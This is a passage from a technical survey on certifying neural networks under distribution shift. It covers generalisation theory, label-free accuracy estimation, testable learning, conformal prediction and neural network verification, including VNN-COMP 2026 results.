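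Specialised methods do much better when people know which feature is unstable and design the training around it. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) planted misleading cues in three text datasets in three ways. They varied each cue's strength between two training environments, then reversed it in the test. IRM beat ordinary training in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse on data like the training data. They trained only a linear layer on top of a fixed language model, which is close to the case the theory covers. Two environments may have been enough because each dataset had only one planted cue. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) describes an image method in which other networks first locate and cut out the object that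 determines the label. The method raised accuracy on the worst-served group of images by 12 to 22 points on three benchmarks. In both studies, the researchers supplied the knowledge of what should stay stable.

### New combinations of familiar parts

A rule can also carry over because it treats the parts of an input separately. Suppose a courier has ten parcel sizes and ten destinations, and every price is a size charge plus a destination charge. The training data contain every size sent to destination A and the smallest size sent to every destination, which makes 19 of the 100 combinations. The other 81 prices follow from

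price(s, d) = price(s, A) + price(smallest, d) − price(smallest, A).

Any model that adds a size term and a destination term, and fits the 19 prices exactly, must get all 100 right. If it is off by up to 10 cents on those 19, it is off by at most 30 cents on the other 81.

The training data must contain every part, in combinations that link the parts to one another. Ten parcels, each with a different size and a different destination, also cover all the sizes and destinations. But we could raise the charge for size 2 by one euro and lower the charge for its destination by the same amount. The ten known prices would stay the same, while the price of sending size 2 anywhere else would change. The earlier dataset of round red and square blue objects has the same defect, so even an additive rule would not determine the labels of the mixed objects.

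The premise about the learner is easy to meet here, by building a network from two separate subnetworks and adding their outputs. The premise about the world is that the courier has no surcharge for combinations such as large parcels to islands. Checking a few of the 81 prices could reveal a surcharge but could not rule one out for the rest.

*Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer et al., 2023) proves a much more general result of this kind. It assumes that each input is produced by a process that combines separate components, and gives conditions on the training combinations and the network's architecture that are sufficient for success on new combinations. Later work allows the components to interact. *Learning by Analogy* (2025) assumes that a hierarchy of hidden variables generates each image. A model can then generalise to a new combination if, for every hidden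 variable, the inputs that variable needs have occurred together in some training example. For example, a model could handle "peacock eating rice" after seeing "chicken eating rice". The condition is easier to satisfy when each variable has fewer inputs.

*From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) has a similar theorem for reasoning in language models, where a new prompt can combine familiar steps in unfamiliar ways. Its experimental results are consistent with the courier example. When the researchers left some basic skills out of the training data, adding examples of those skills in isolation did not restore performance on deeper problems, and the model needed examples that combined the skills.

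Nobody observes the hidden variables behind natural images and text, so nobody can list which combinations have occurred. But researchers can look for signs of the required structure inside a trained network. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove that, under standard training, a model that generalises to unseen combinations must represent an image as a sum of one component per concept, with the components of different concepts at right angles. They found that three families of image models, CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, partly have this structure, and that models with more of it did better on unseen combinations. Checking for the structure can rule out a network, but it can't prove that a network will generalise, because the structure is only a necessary condition.

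### Inputs longer than any in training

A model generalises in length if it learns a task from short inputs and can then do it on longer ones. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, do this on some tasks but not others. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) points out that using a larger model or more training examples often makes little difference.

Huang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, developed a theory of which tasks transformers can learn from short inputs and still perform correctly on longer ones. Among all transformers that fit the short inputs, their idealised learner picks the simplest, as measured by a norm-based penalty. For a certain class of tasks, they proved that this learner gets all longer inputs right once the training inputs are long enough. The theory predicts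 that transformers will generalise to longer inputs when copying strings in which no symbol repeats, but not when copying strings with repeats or computing parity (whether the number of 1s in a string is odd). Their experiments with trained transformers largely matched these predictions.

A guarantee that holds "once the inputs are long enough" is of little use unless we know how long that is. *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) derives bounds by matching each long input with a shorter one on which the transformer computes nearly the same thing. One term in the mismatch shrinks as n^(−1/3), where n is the length of the shorter input, so n must grow eightfold to halve that term. The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the weights that determine how strongly one symbol influences another. One can compute the size of these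 weights for a trained network, but even an exponent of 10 multiplies the bound by about 22,000.

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (2026) proves an exact result for transformers that store their internal numbers with fixed precision. If two of them give the same output on every input up to a certain length, they give the same output on inputs of every length. A classical argument about finite-state machines illustrates the idea. When two machines with ten states each read the same string of 0s and 1s, they can pass through at most 100 different pairs of states. If some string leads to a pair where their outputs differ, we can cut out every stretch that returns the machines to an earlier pair. The shortened string has at most 99 symbols and still leads to the pair where the outputs differ. Two machines that give the same output on all strings of up to 99 symbols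 therefore give the same output on all strings.

The transformer result requires that some fixed-precision transformer can compute the target rule, and that the trained network matches this rule on every input up to the required length. The second condition can be checked in principle, but the small example has about 6 × 10²⁹ strings of length 99 alone. Testing a random sample of them could miss rare disagreements, so the paper also derives statistical bounds. In the theory of Huang and colleagues, the gap is that nobody has shown that ordinary training finds the simplest transformer that fits the data.

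The premise that the rule stays the same at deployment is much better supported for these tasks than for the clinic or the courier. Copying and parity have mathematical definitions that cover strings of every length, so the correct answer cannot change, and one can prove which kinds of transformer can compute them. Summarising a long contract has no such definition, and a proof about copying does not extend to it.

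## Can data from deployment certify a network without full labelling?

Copying and parity have definitions that fix the correct answer for every input, but most tasks do not. For those tasks, the most direct evidence about Q comes from deployment. A hospital that installs a network soon has thousands of new scans, but a doctor has to examine each one to label it correctly. So people often have many inputs from Q and few or no labels. By the two-worlds argument, unlabelled inputs alone cannot certify a network, but they can support useful estimates and, with a further assumption, theorems.

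### Estimating accuracy from other networks

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained many models on the same data and measured each model's accuracy on labelled test sets from P and from Q. Before plotting one accuracy against the other, they applied the probit transform Φ⁻¹, which gives the point on a standard normal curve with that share of the curve to its left. It turns 50% into 0 and 95% into 1.645. For many pairs of datasets, the models then lay almost exactly on a straight line:

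Φ⁻¹(accuracy under Q) = a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy under P) + b.

The line explained 99.5% of the variation among 1,060 models tested on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for CIFAR-10, and 98.4% among 162 models tested on later satellite images. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved the model along the line.

Finding a and b this way requires labels from Q. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) avoid this in *Agreement-on-the-Line* by measuring agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer. They found that when the accuracies of neural networks lie on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks do too, with nearly the same a and b. So one can fit the line to agreements, which need no labels, and use it to estimate a network's accuracy under Q from its accuracy under P.

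On CIFAR-10.1 the agreement line has a = 0.857 and b = −0.205. For a network with 95% accuracy under P, it gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, which corresponds to an estimated accuracy of 88.6% on CIFAR-10.1. The line fitted to labelled data gives 87.9%. On CIFAR-10.2, another such test set, the two figures are 87.6% and 83.6%, so the estimate is four points too high. A refined version of the method also uses each network's agreement with the others on Q. Its average error was 0.3 to 2.1 percentage points on seven of the eight shifts with a strong line, and 3.9 points on CIFAR-10.2.

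Some shifts have no such line. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy at the original hospitals scored from about 50% to 95% at a new one. The agreements scattered just as widely, so a user without labels can at least see that the line is missing. The refined method's estimates on this dataset were off by 5.5 points on average, a smaller error than that of the alternatives Baek and colleagues tried.

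A good linear fit is still not proof, because networks can agree on a wrong answer. In the earlier BERT experiment, none of the 100 runs scored above 4% on one type of sentence pair. Any two runs were therefore both wrong on at least 92% of those pairs, and they agreed on all of these because only one wrong answer was possible.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

Average thresholded confidence, the method in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022), needs only one network. It uses labelled data from P to find a confidence threshold at which the share of examples below the threshold equals the network's error rate. The estimated error under Q is the share of deployment inputs below the same threshold. Suppose a network gets 8% of validation images wrong, and its confidence is below 0.7 on 8% of all validation images.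 The threshold is then 0.7, and if the network's confidence is below 0.7 on 20% of deployment images, the estimated error is 20%.

The average error of these estimates was between 0.4 and 5.8 percentage points on most benchmarks. It was much larger when familiar classes contained new kinds of object, such as when a network trained to recognise dogs from some breeds is tested on others. On four datasets of this type, the average error ranged from 6.6 to 18.3 points with the better of two confidence scores.

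Garg and colleagues also prove that no method can estimate accuracy under every shift. Without an assumption about the classifier, one can determine its accuracy under Q only if the assumptions about the shift determine the correct answers there. Two standard assumptions can give different accuracy estimates from the same data. Suppose half the patients in the training data are ill, and a scan is dark for 90% of ill patients and 30% of healthy ones. A classifier that labels every dark scan "ill" has an error of 20%. In deployment, the share of dark scans falls from 60% to 36%.

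- Under label shift, the disease has become rarer, and 10% of patients are now ill. The classifier misses a tenth of them and raises a false alarm for 30% of the others, so its error is 28%.
- Under covariate shift, a dark scan still means a 75% chance of illness and a light one 12.5%. The error is 0.36 × 25% + 0.64 × 12.5% = 17%.

The error rises in one case and falls in the other, although the unlabelled scans are the same. Statistics computed from unlabelled data depend only on the distribution of inputs, so with enough data we can use them to detect a change in that distribution, but not a change in the correct labels for the same inputs.

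### How well the estimates hold up

*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that wrong training labels combined with irrelevant features can reverse the usual relation, making models with higher accuracy under P do worse under Q. A line can also hold on average but fail for some groups, as Salaudeen and colleagues found. To find these groups, Salaudeen trained thousands of models on data from one setting and looked for examples from another that the most accurate models got wrong, according to the MIT EECS article *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*. The search needs labels from Q, so a user without them could not repeat it.

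*ODP-Bench* compares ten predictors of accuracy, including agreement and thresholded confidence, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most predictors ranked performance well on artificially corrupted images but generally failed on natural shifts. Earlier studies relied heavily on corrupted images, so they probably overstated how well the methods work.

Results can also depend on the mix of classes. *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* (2026) compares ways to choose a model for blood-cell images from a new source. When the cell types were balanced in the test data, choosing by accuracy on the original data gave a model 0.235 below the best one on the study's performance score, and choosing by agreement reduced this gap to 0.051. Choosing the model whose predictions were spread most evenly over the cell types found the best one, but failed consistently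 when some cell types were much more common than others, as in real blood. The study did not test agreement under that condition.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) attributes such failures partly to methods that rely only on evidence from the model under test, whose predictions may be biased after a shift. It adds evidence from a second, more general model. This should help when the two models make different mistakes, but unlabelled data cannot show whether they do.

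### Training a critic to find the worst plausible rule

For a certificate, an estimate that is right on average is not enough. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, therefore look for an upper limit. For a network f and another classifier h, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

Δ(f, h) = Pr_Q(f ≠ h) − Pr_P(f ≠ h).

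If y* is the correct labelling rule, f's disagreement with y* is its error, so

R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + Δ(f, y*).

Calculating the last term requires labels from Q. Rosenfeld and Garg replace y* with a critic, a simple classifier trained to agree with f on inputs from P and disagree with it on inputs from Q. They then assume that f's disagreement with y* increases from P to Q by no more than its disagreement with the critic h they found, so Δ(f, y*) ≤ Δ(f, h). It follows that R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + Δ(f, h), and the right-hand side can be estimated from labelled data from P and unlabelled data from Q.

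Hoeffding's inequality supplies the allowance for chance. Each of the n_P examples from P can change the estimate by up to 2/n_P, because it affects both the error and the disagreement, and each of the n_Q inputs from Q can change it by up to 1/n_Q. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true value of the right-hand side exceeds its estimate by at most

√((n_P + 4n_Q) · ln(1/δ) / (2 · n_P · n_Q)).

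With 10,000 examples from each distribution and 99% confidence, this is about 3.4 percentage points. The calculation must use data that the critic was not trained on.

In the example with round and square objects, the critic for a network that follows shape is the colour rule, and the bound is 50%, the lowest valid certificate for that network. This bound is usually much tighter than the older one from Ben-David and colleagues because it depends only on rules that contradict the network, rather than on every pair of rules in a class.

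Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 image benchmarks. Their critics were linear functions of either the network's last-layer features or its final class scores. The table shows results for networks that were not trained to make P and Q look alike.

| Method | Average distance from the true error | Cases where the true error was within the stated limit | Average shortfall in the other cases |
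|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30.0% | 8.4 points |
| Critic using features | 28.1 points | 100% | none |
| Critic using class scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
| Critic using class scores, no allowance for chance | 8.3 points | 75.6% | 7.2 points |

Thresholded confidence was closest on average but understated the error in 70% of cases. It was proposed as an estimate, so this is not a flaw in itself, but it makes the method unsuitable as a certificate. The critic using class scores almost always gave a valid limit, but with a wider margin.

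Confidence in that limit depends on the assumption about the critic. Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that, apart from the allowance for chance, the assumption is equivalent to the bound, so only labels from Q can confirm it. They defend it on the grounds that nobody chooses the correct rule to make a particular network fail. They add that if the truth were the worst case, test accuracy would be exactly 0%, "and when does that ever happen?" Some of the BERT runs did score 0% on swapped sentences, although researchers had designed those sentences to expose a shortcut.

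A critic can also miss a plausible rule because it receives only the network's features or class scores, not the inputs themselves. If the features leave out colour, the bound falls to 0 whichever rule is correct, just as the divergence did earlier when colour was missing from the inputs. Rosenfeld and Garg predicted this problem for training methods that make the features of P and Q look alike, and for networks trained this way the bound computed from class scores held in only 75% of cases. An ordinary network that classifies by shape could have the same problem, since its class scores could also ignore colour.

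### Accepting with a guarantee or rejecting

Another approach is to let the algorithm decline. In testable learning with distribution shift, which Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, introduced, an algorithm receives labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q. It either accepts and outputs a classifier, or rejects. In the simplest version, some rule in a known class gives the correct answer on both distributions, and the algorithm must meet two conditions:

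- Soundness: with probability at least 1 − δ, if the algorithm accepts, its classifier has an error of at most ε under Q.
- Completeness: if the inputs have the same distribution under P and Q, the algorithm accepts with probability at least 1 − δ.

An algorithm that always rejected would be sound but not complete. Neither condition requires it to accept a harmless shift.

An algorithm can meet both conditions by comparing moments, which are averages of products of the input's features. It estimates all moments up to some degree k on the deployment inputs and rejects if any differs noticeably from its value under P. Otherwise it fits a polynomial of degree k to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign as the classifier.

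In the shape and colour example, let shape be +1 for round and −1 for square, and colour +1 for red and −1 for blue. Both features average 0 under P and under Q, so a test of degree 1 does not detect the difference. Their product averages 1 under P, where round objects are always red, and 0 under Q, so a test of degree 2 rejects. It is right to reject here because the data do not determine which rule is correct.

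Matching moments give a guarantee because the squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. The proof applies to rules that lie, on every possible input, between two low-degree polynomials whose average squared gap under P is small. If the moments match, the gap is also small under Q, and the fitted polynomial is as close to both under Q as it was under P. The correct rule lies between them even on inputs that P never produces, so the classifier must agree with it on most of Q.

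If no rule in the class is perfect on both distributions, the guaranteed error grows in proportion to λ, the term in the bound of Ben-David and colleagues that nobody can estimate without labels from Q. Klivans and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. If the correct labels change but the input distribution does not, completeness requires the algorithm to accept, and the theorem remains true only because λ is then large.

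The computation the test needs also grows quickly with the number of features. There are about 4.6 million moments up to degree 4 with 100 features, and about 3.7 trillion with the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image. Faster algorithms exist for some simple types of classifier, such as those that separate two classes with a flat boundary through the origin. For others, including convex regions, Klivans and colleagues prove that the running time must grow exponentially with the number of features.

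Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift*, extend the approach to networks that predict numbers. For networks with one hidden layer of sigmoid units, which are smooth S-shaped functions, the running time is polynomial in the number of features and in 1/ε. This requires training inputs of limited size whose distribution meets a further technical condition, weights within fixed limits, and limits on the answers under both P and Q. Deeper networks are also covered, but at a much higher cost. For a general class with k units in the first hidden layer and t layers of weights, the running time contains a factor of about

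2^(k·√k·2^(t−1)/ε).

With 10 units, three layers and ε = 0.1, the exponent is already about 1,300, ignoring constants and logarithms. The algorithm also outputs its own classifier, essentially a polynomial regression, rather than certifying an already trained network. It guarantees that this classifier does nearly as well as the best network in the class, up to the unavoidable λ.

### Guarantees for sets of answers and for selected inputs

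Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a single one. A score measures how badly each answer fits an input, and labelled calibration examples show how large this score usually is for the correct answer. With 99 calibration examples, one can keep every answer whose score is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score. If the new example comes from the same source, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th among the 100 scores, so the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%. This probability is an average over inputs, and the set may miss the correct answer much more often for a particular group.

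After a shift, the places in the ranking are no longer equally likely. Weighted conformal prediction corrects for this by weighting each calibration example based on the density ratio. Its coverage guarantee holds under covariate shift if the ratio is known, and the method has the same limits as importance weighting, discussed earlier.

Sometimes the calibration needs no labels. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, use the ranking argument to certify that six mild changes, such as a small rotation or blur, will not alter a network's answer. On unlabelled images, they measure how far these changes move the network's class scores. They certify a new image if its leading class is ahead by more than nearly all of these movements could overturn. The rate of certified answers that changed stayed within the chosen limit in all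 84 runs. Since the calibration images can come from Q, unlabelled deployment data can provide this guarantee. But it covers only the stability of the answer, not its correctness, and on a set of retinal images many of the wrong answers were stable.

In selective prediction, the network answers only when a score such as its confidence is high enough, and passes the other cases to a person. The guarantee bounds the error rate among the answers it gives, usually with the exact binomial limit. *Available Guardrails* calculates how many labelled answers this takes. If at least 90% of the answers given must be correct and the true error rate is 5%, an 80% chance of obtaining the certificate requires 179 labelled answers. If 50 groups of users each need a certificate and all 50 must hold together with 95% confidence, each group needs 450 labelled answers. If the true error rate is 9%, each group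 needs 13,407.

The same paper tests such a system after a shift. The system sorts customers' requests by purpose, and the target precision is again 90%. In the test described earlier, exact reweighting met this target after the mix of requests changed, but this requires knowing the new mix. With weights estimated from the data, the system answered 68.7% of requests instead of 45.5%, but its precision was 86.7%, below the target.

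### Changed answers and a few labels

*Available Guardrails* also simulates a change in the correct labels by turning some of the network's confident correct answers into errors without changing the inputs. Reweighting cannot correct for such a change. At the 5% level of change, recalibrating on newly labelled deployment data restored precision to 91.3%, and the system answered 51.7% of requests. At the 10% level, the method could not certify any threshold, so the system would have had to pass every request to a person.

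Noticing such a change takes time. A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a 2.5% change in the answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Small changes are hard to see because they are similar in size to chance variation. If the error rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, 100 labelled answers contain 2.5 more errors on average, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 2. A single test with a 5% false-alarm rate needs about 540 labels to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. If people label one request in 20, the system handles about 11,000 requests while they collect those labels, and it makes about 270 additional errors.

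A small labelled sample is far more useful for certification than for early warning. If the network makes 15 errors on 300 randomly chosen deployment inputs, the exact binomial upper limit on its risk under Q is about 7.6%, with 95% confidence. This is the same held-out test with Q in place of P, so the limit is valid however Q differs from P and doesn't require a critic, density ratio or λ.

Fewer labels are needed when unlabelled data and a justified premise show which inputs to label. Suppose covariate shift holds, and 10% of deployment photographs are of a kind absent from training. Without labels, a certificate must count all 10% as possible errors. If people label 300 photographs of the new kind and find no errors, the rule of three limits the error rate on that kind to about 1%, which adds only 0.1 percentage points to the total. In the shape and colour example, unlabelled data show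 that the two rules disagree on the mixed objects. If we know that one of the rules is correct, labelling a single mixed object is enough to tell which one, and the certified error bound for a network that follows the correct rule falls from 50% to 0.

These limits apply to the distribution the labelled sample was drawn from. If the correct answers change a month later, the old labels won't show it, so someone has to label new examples.

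## What does a neural network verifier prove about new inputs?

Unlike the methods in the previous section, a neural network verifier needs no sample from Q. It takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a claim about the outputs, and tries to prove the claim for every input in the region, including inputs nobody has observed. A proof therefore holds for every Q whose inputs all lie in the region. If the claim is false, a good verifier returns a counterexample, which is an input in the region that violates the claim.

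### A proof for a network with two units

Most verifiers specialise in networks of rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0, so ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). Suppose a network receives a single number x between −1 and 1, the amount by which someone has darkened or brightened a photograph of a cat. It computes two scores,

dog = ReLU(x) and cat = ReLU(x + 0.5) + 0.1,

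and answers with the higher one. We want to prove that it answers "cat" for every x in the range. Write D for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 0.5). The claim is true if D is always below 0.1.

A ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so a solver can split the problem into cases. If x is at most 0, the first unit outputs 0, and D is −ReLU(x + 0.5), which is never positive. If x is above 0, both units output their inputs, and D is x − (x + 0.5) = −0.5. The two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so D never exceeds 0. In larger networks, each case is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. However, n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases, which is about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

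Bound propagation avoids the cases by calculating limits layer by layer. In its simplest form, it tracks an interval for each unit. The first unit outputs between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 1.5, so D is at most 1 − 0 = 1. This limit is too weak to prove the claim because it doesn't account for both units depending on the same x. For D to equal 1, x would have to be 1 for the first unit to output 1 and at most −0.5 for the second to output 0.

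A linear relaxation keeps track of x by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above (x + 1)/2, the line that joins its two end points. ReLU(x + 0.5) is never below a·(x + 0.5), for any slope a between 0 and 1. Therefore

D ≤ (x + 1)/2 − a·(x + 0.5).

The largest value of the right-hand side is 1 for a = 0 and 0.5 for a = 1. For a = 0.5, the terms with x cancel and leave 0.25. Leading verifiers adjust such slopes automatically, but here even the best slope gives 0.25, which is above 0.1. At x = −0.5, the lines allow the first unit to output 0.25, although its actual output is 0.

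Branch and bound combines the two ideas. The solver first tries the relaxation, and if that fails, it splits one unit into its two cases and relaxes the rest again. In the example, one split is enough. In large networks, many units never change sign within the region, and the relaxation often settles many cases at once, so the solver may need to examine only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ cases.

### Soundness, completeness and hardness

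The relaxation is sound, meaning it never proves a false claim, but it is incomplete, since it could not decide a true claim about two units. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time, and splitting makes a verifier complete for ReLU networks. Searching for counterexamples by following the network's gradient, by contrast, can refute a claim but never prove one.

Nobody knows a complete method that is fast on every network, and there is a strong reason to doubt that one exists. Such a method would also solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The unit

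ReLU(1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃)

outputs 0 if this clause is true and 1 if it is false, so one output of a network can count the false clauses. The inputs may also lie between 0 and 1, so a second output adds up ReLU(xᵢ) − ReLU(2xᵢ − 1) over all variables. This is 0 when every xᵢ is 0 or 1 and positive otherwise. An input that makes both outputs 0 exists exactly when some choice of values makes every clause true. 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast algorithm for it would also solve a large family of other problems for which nobody has found one. Since checking a proposed counterexample is easy, verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete too.

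### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Worst-case hardness does not determine how verifiers perform on typical problems. The best evidence of typical performance comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run all the tools on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams competed on 16 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 claims.

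The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of these claims, proving 1,982 and refuting 1,182. A deliberately simple tool settled 46% by searching for counterexamples and then trying a linear relaxation without splitting. On a benchmark of disguised 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, four tools settled all 100 claims. The table shows the winner's results on some of the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
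|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, networks with binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of the claims about it allow changes to only a single pixel. The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller and much harder to verify, partly because they contain more complicated operations than ReLUs. The transformer and CIFAR-100 benchmarks also exclude images that a simple relaxation could verify, so their results understate how often a proof succeeds on a random image. Even so, the 8-billion-parameter safety judge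 described earlier is a transformer nearly 60 times as large as VGG16.

Training a network to be easy to verify makes more proofs possible but lowers its accuracy. In one benchmark of image classifiers trained this way, two CIFAR-10 networks were verified against changes of up to 8/255 in each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The more accurate network classified 57.7% of the test images correctly. For 34.6% of the test images, α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and would stay the same under any such change.

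A proof is also only as reliable as the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, on a benchmark whose designers had hidden counterexamples where ordinary searches rarely find them. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer claims, 77 more than the winner. That benchmark contains hardly any known counterexamples, so false proofs would go undetected. The organisers penalised ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers produced in two months with the AI tool Claude Code, received no penalties in the regular track. This is encouraging but does not prove its code sound. As a longer-term goal, Ladner and colleagues want to require verifiers to supply proofs with their positive answers.

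### Rounding in the deployed network

Many verification methods assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting before adding gives 1. Two processors that add numbers in different orders can therefore compute slightly different scores for the same image. If the cat score exceeds the dog score by a tiny amount in exact arithmetic, the deployed network may answer "dog" despite a correct proof that the exact-arithmetic network answers "cat".

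The competition's organisers faced this problem when tools contradicted each other. Since 2026 they have accepted a counterexample as a refutation only if its input lies exactly inside the region and its output violates the claim when computed with a fixed version of a standard program on an ordinary processor. If the output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the result does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases reproducible but does not settle which answer is right on other machines.

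A proof still holds despite rounding if the proved margin is larger than any possible rounding error, or if the verifier accounts for rounding. PyRAT's developers report that their tool does this on ordinary processors. Storing the weights with fewer bits to save memory creates a different network, which needs its own proof.

### The same answer is not always the right answer

Most image benchmarks concern local robustness, the claim that a network gives the same answer to every image close to a given one. "Close" usually means that no colour value changes by more than a small amount, 1/255 for the transformers above. Two photographs of the same cat differ by far more than that. One benchmark includes camera movements, but over distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Proofs around all the test images would therefore cover almost none of the images that a network receives in use.

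One could instead run the verifier on each new image as it arrives, but a wrong answer can be stable too, as with the retinal images mentioned earlier. Franco, Lorenz and colleagues, in *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance*, measured how often this happens with small networks that recognise ten kinds of traffic sign. On ordinary test images, stability was a useful indicator of correctness. In one of their examples, keeping only the answers certified as stable reduced correct answers from about 90% of all images to 80%, and wrong ones from 8% to 2%. The error rate among the answers given fell from about 8% to 2.4%.

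The benefit shrank when the researchers altered the images. They varied the size of the certified region and measured how well it separated right answers from wrong ones, on a scale where 100% is perfect and 50% is no better than chance. The table gives the results for a convolutional network trained in the standard way.

| Test images | Accuracy | Separation of right from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
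| Unaltered | 92.7% | 85.7% |
| Rotated by up to 30 degrees | 63.8% | 69.0% |
| Rescaled by factors from 0.1 to 1 | 38.6% | 50.9% |

On the rescaled images most answers were wrong, and stability gave almost no indication of which ones.

Franco and colleagues also proved that certificates become easier to obtain very far from the training data. A ReLU network divides its inputs into finitely many regions and is linear in each. If we multiply an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there, the gap between the two highest class scores usually grows at a constant rate. Suppose a network with one input has its last change of slope at x = 4, and the gap beyond that point is 2x − 4. The network's answer is then stable for changes of up to 6 at x = 10 and up to 996 at x = 1,000, even if the network never trained on inputs above 4.

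Franco and colleagues concede that this is unlikely to occur with images, whose colour values have a fixed range. Still, one of their networks, which had also been trained to be less confident about unrelated photographs, gave more stable answers on irrelevant images than on traffic signs. Certifying this network's answers separated traffic signs from three other image collections with a score of 19–34%, well below chance, compared with about 97% or more for standard detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They regard this as confirmation of their theorem. Their other explanation, that the extra training flattened the network's output on unrelated images, seems more likely, because networks trained in other ways on the same signs scored 55–72%.

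### Comparing networks over a whole domain

Verifiers can also compare networks with one another on inputs far from the training data. Amir, Maayan and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains*, start from the idea that successful networks resemble each other while each unsuccessful one fails in its own way. They train several networks that differ only in their random seed, choose a range for each input in the new domain, and calculate for every pair

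the largest value of |N₁(x) − N₂(x)| over all inputs x in the domain.

To find this value, they join the two networks into one that feeds the same input to both. They then use the verifier to check whether any input makes the outputs differ by at least some amount, and repeat with larger or smaller amounts until the value is precise enough. For example, the functions x and ReLU(x) agree everywhere on [0, 1], so no test there can distinguish them. On [−1, 0], the verifier would find a largest difference of 1, at x = −1.

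Each network's disagreement score is its average disagreement over all pairs that include it. Amir and colleagues remove the quarter of the networks with the highest scores, recalculate, and repeat until the remaining scores are similar. They tried this on four tasks, using only networks that had done well under the training conditions.

| Task | New domain | Networks | Failed in the new domain | Kept | Failures kept |
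|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole on a cart | Positions up to 10 from the centre, instead of 2.4 | 16 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
| Drive a car out of a valley | More distant goal, car starts by rolling backwards | 16 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Control the rate of Internet traffic | Starting rate up to 8 times the link's capacity, instead of 1.5 | 16 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Add two of ten numbers | Numbers up to ±1,000, instead of ±10 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

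Choosing the same numbers of networks at random would avoid every failure in all four tasks only about once in 59,000 attempts, so agreement clearly helped identify the networks that worked. The addition task was easier than it looks because its ten networks were the five best and five worst of 50 in the new domain. The method also discarded 15 of the 29 networks that worked.

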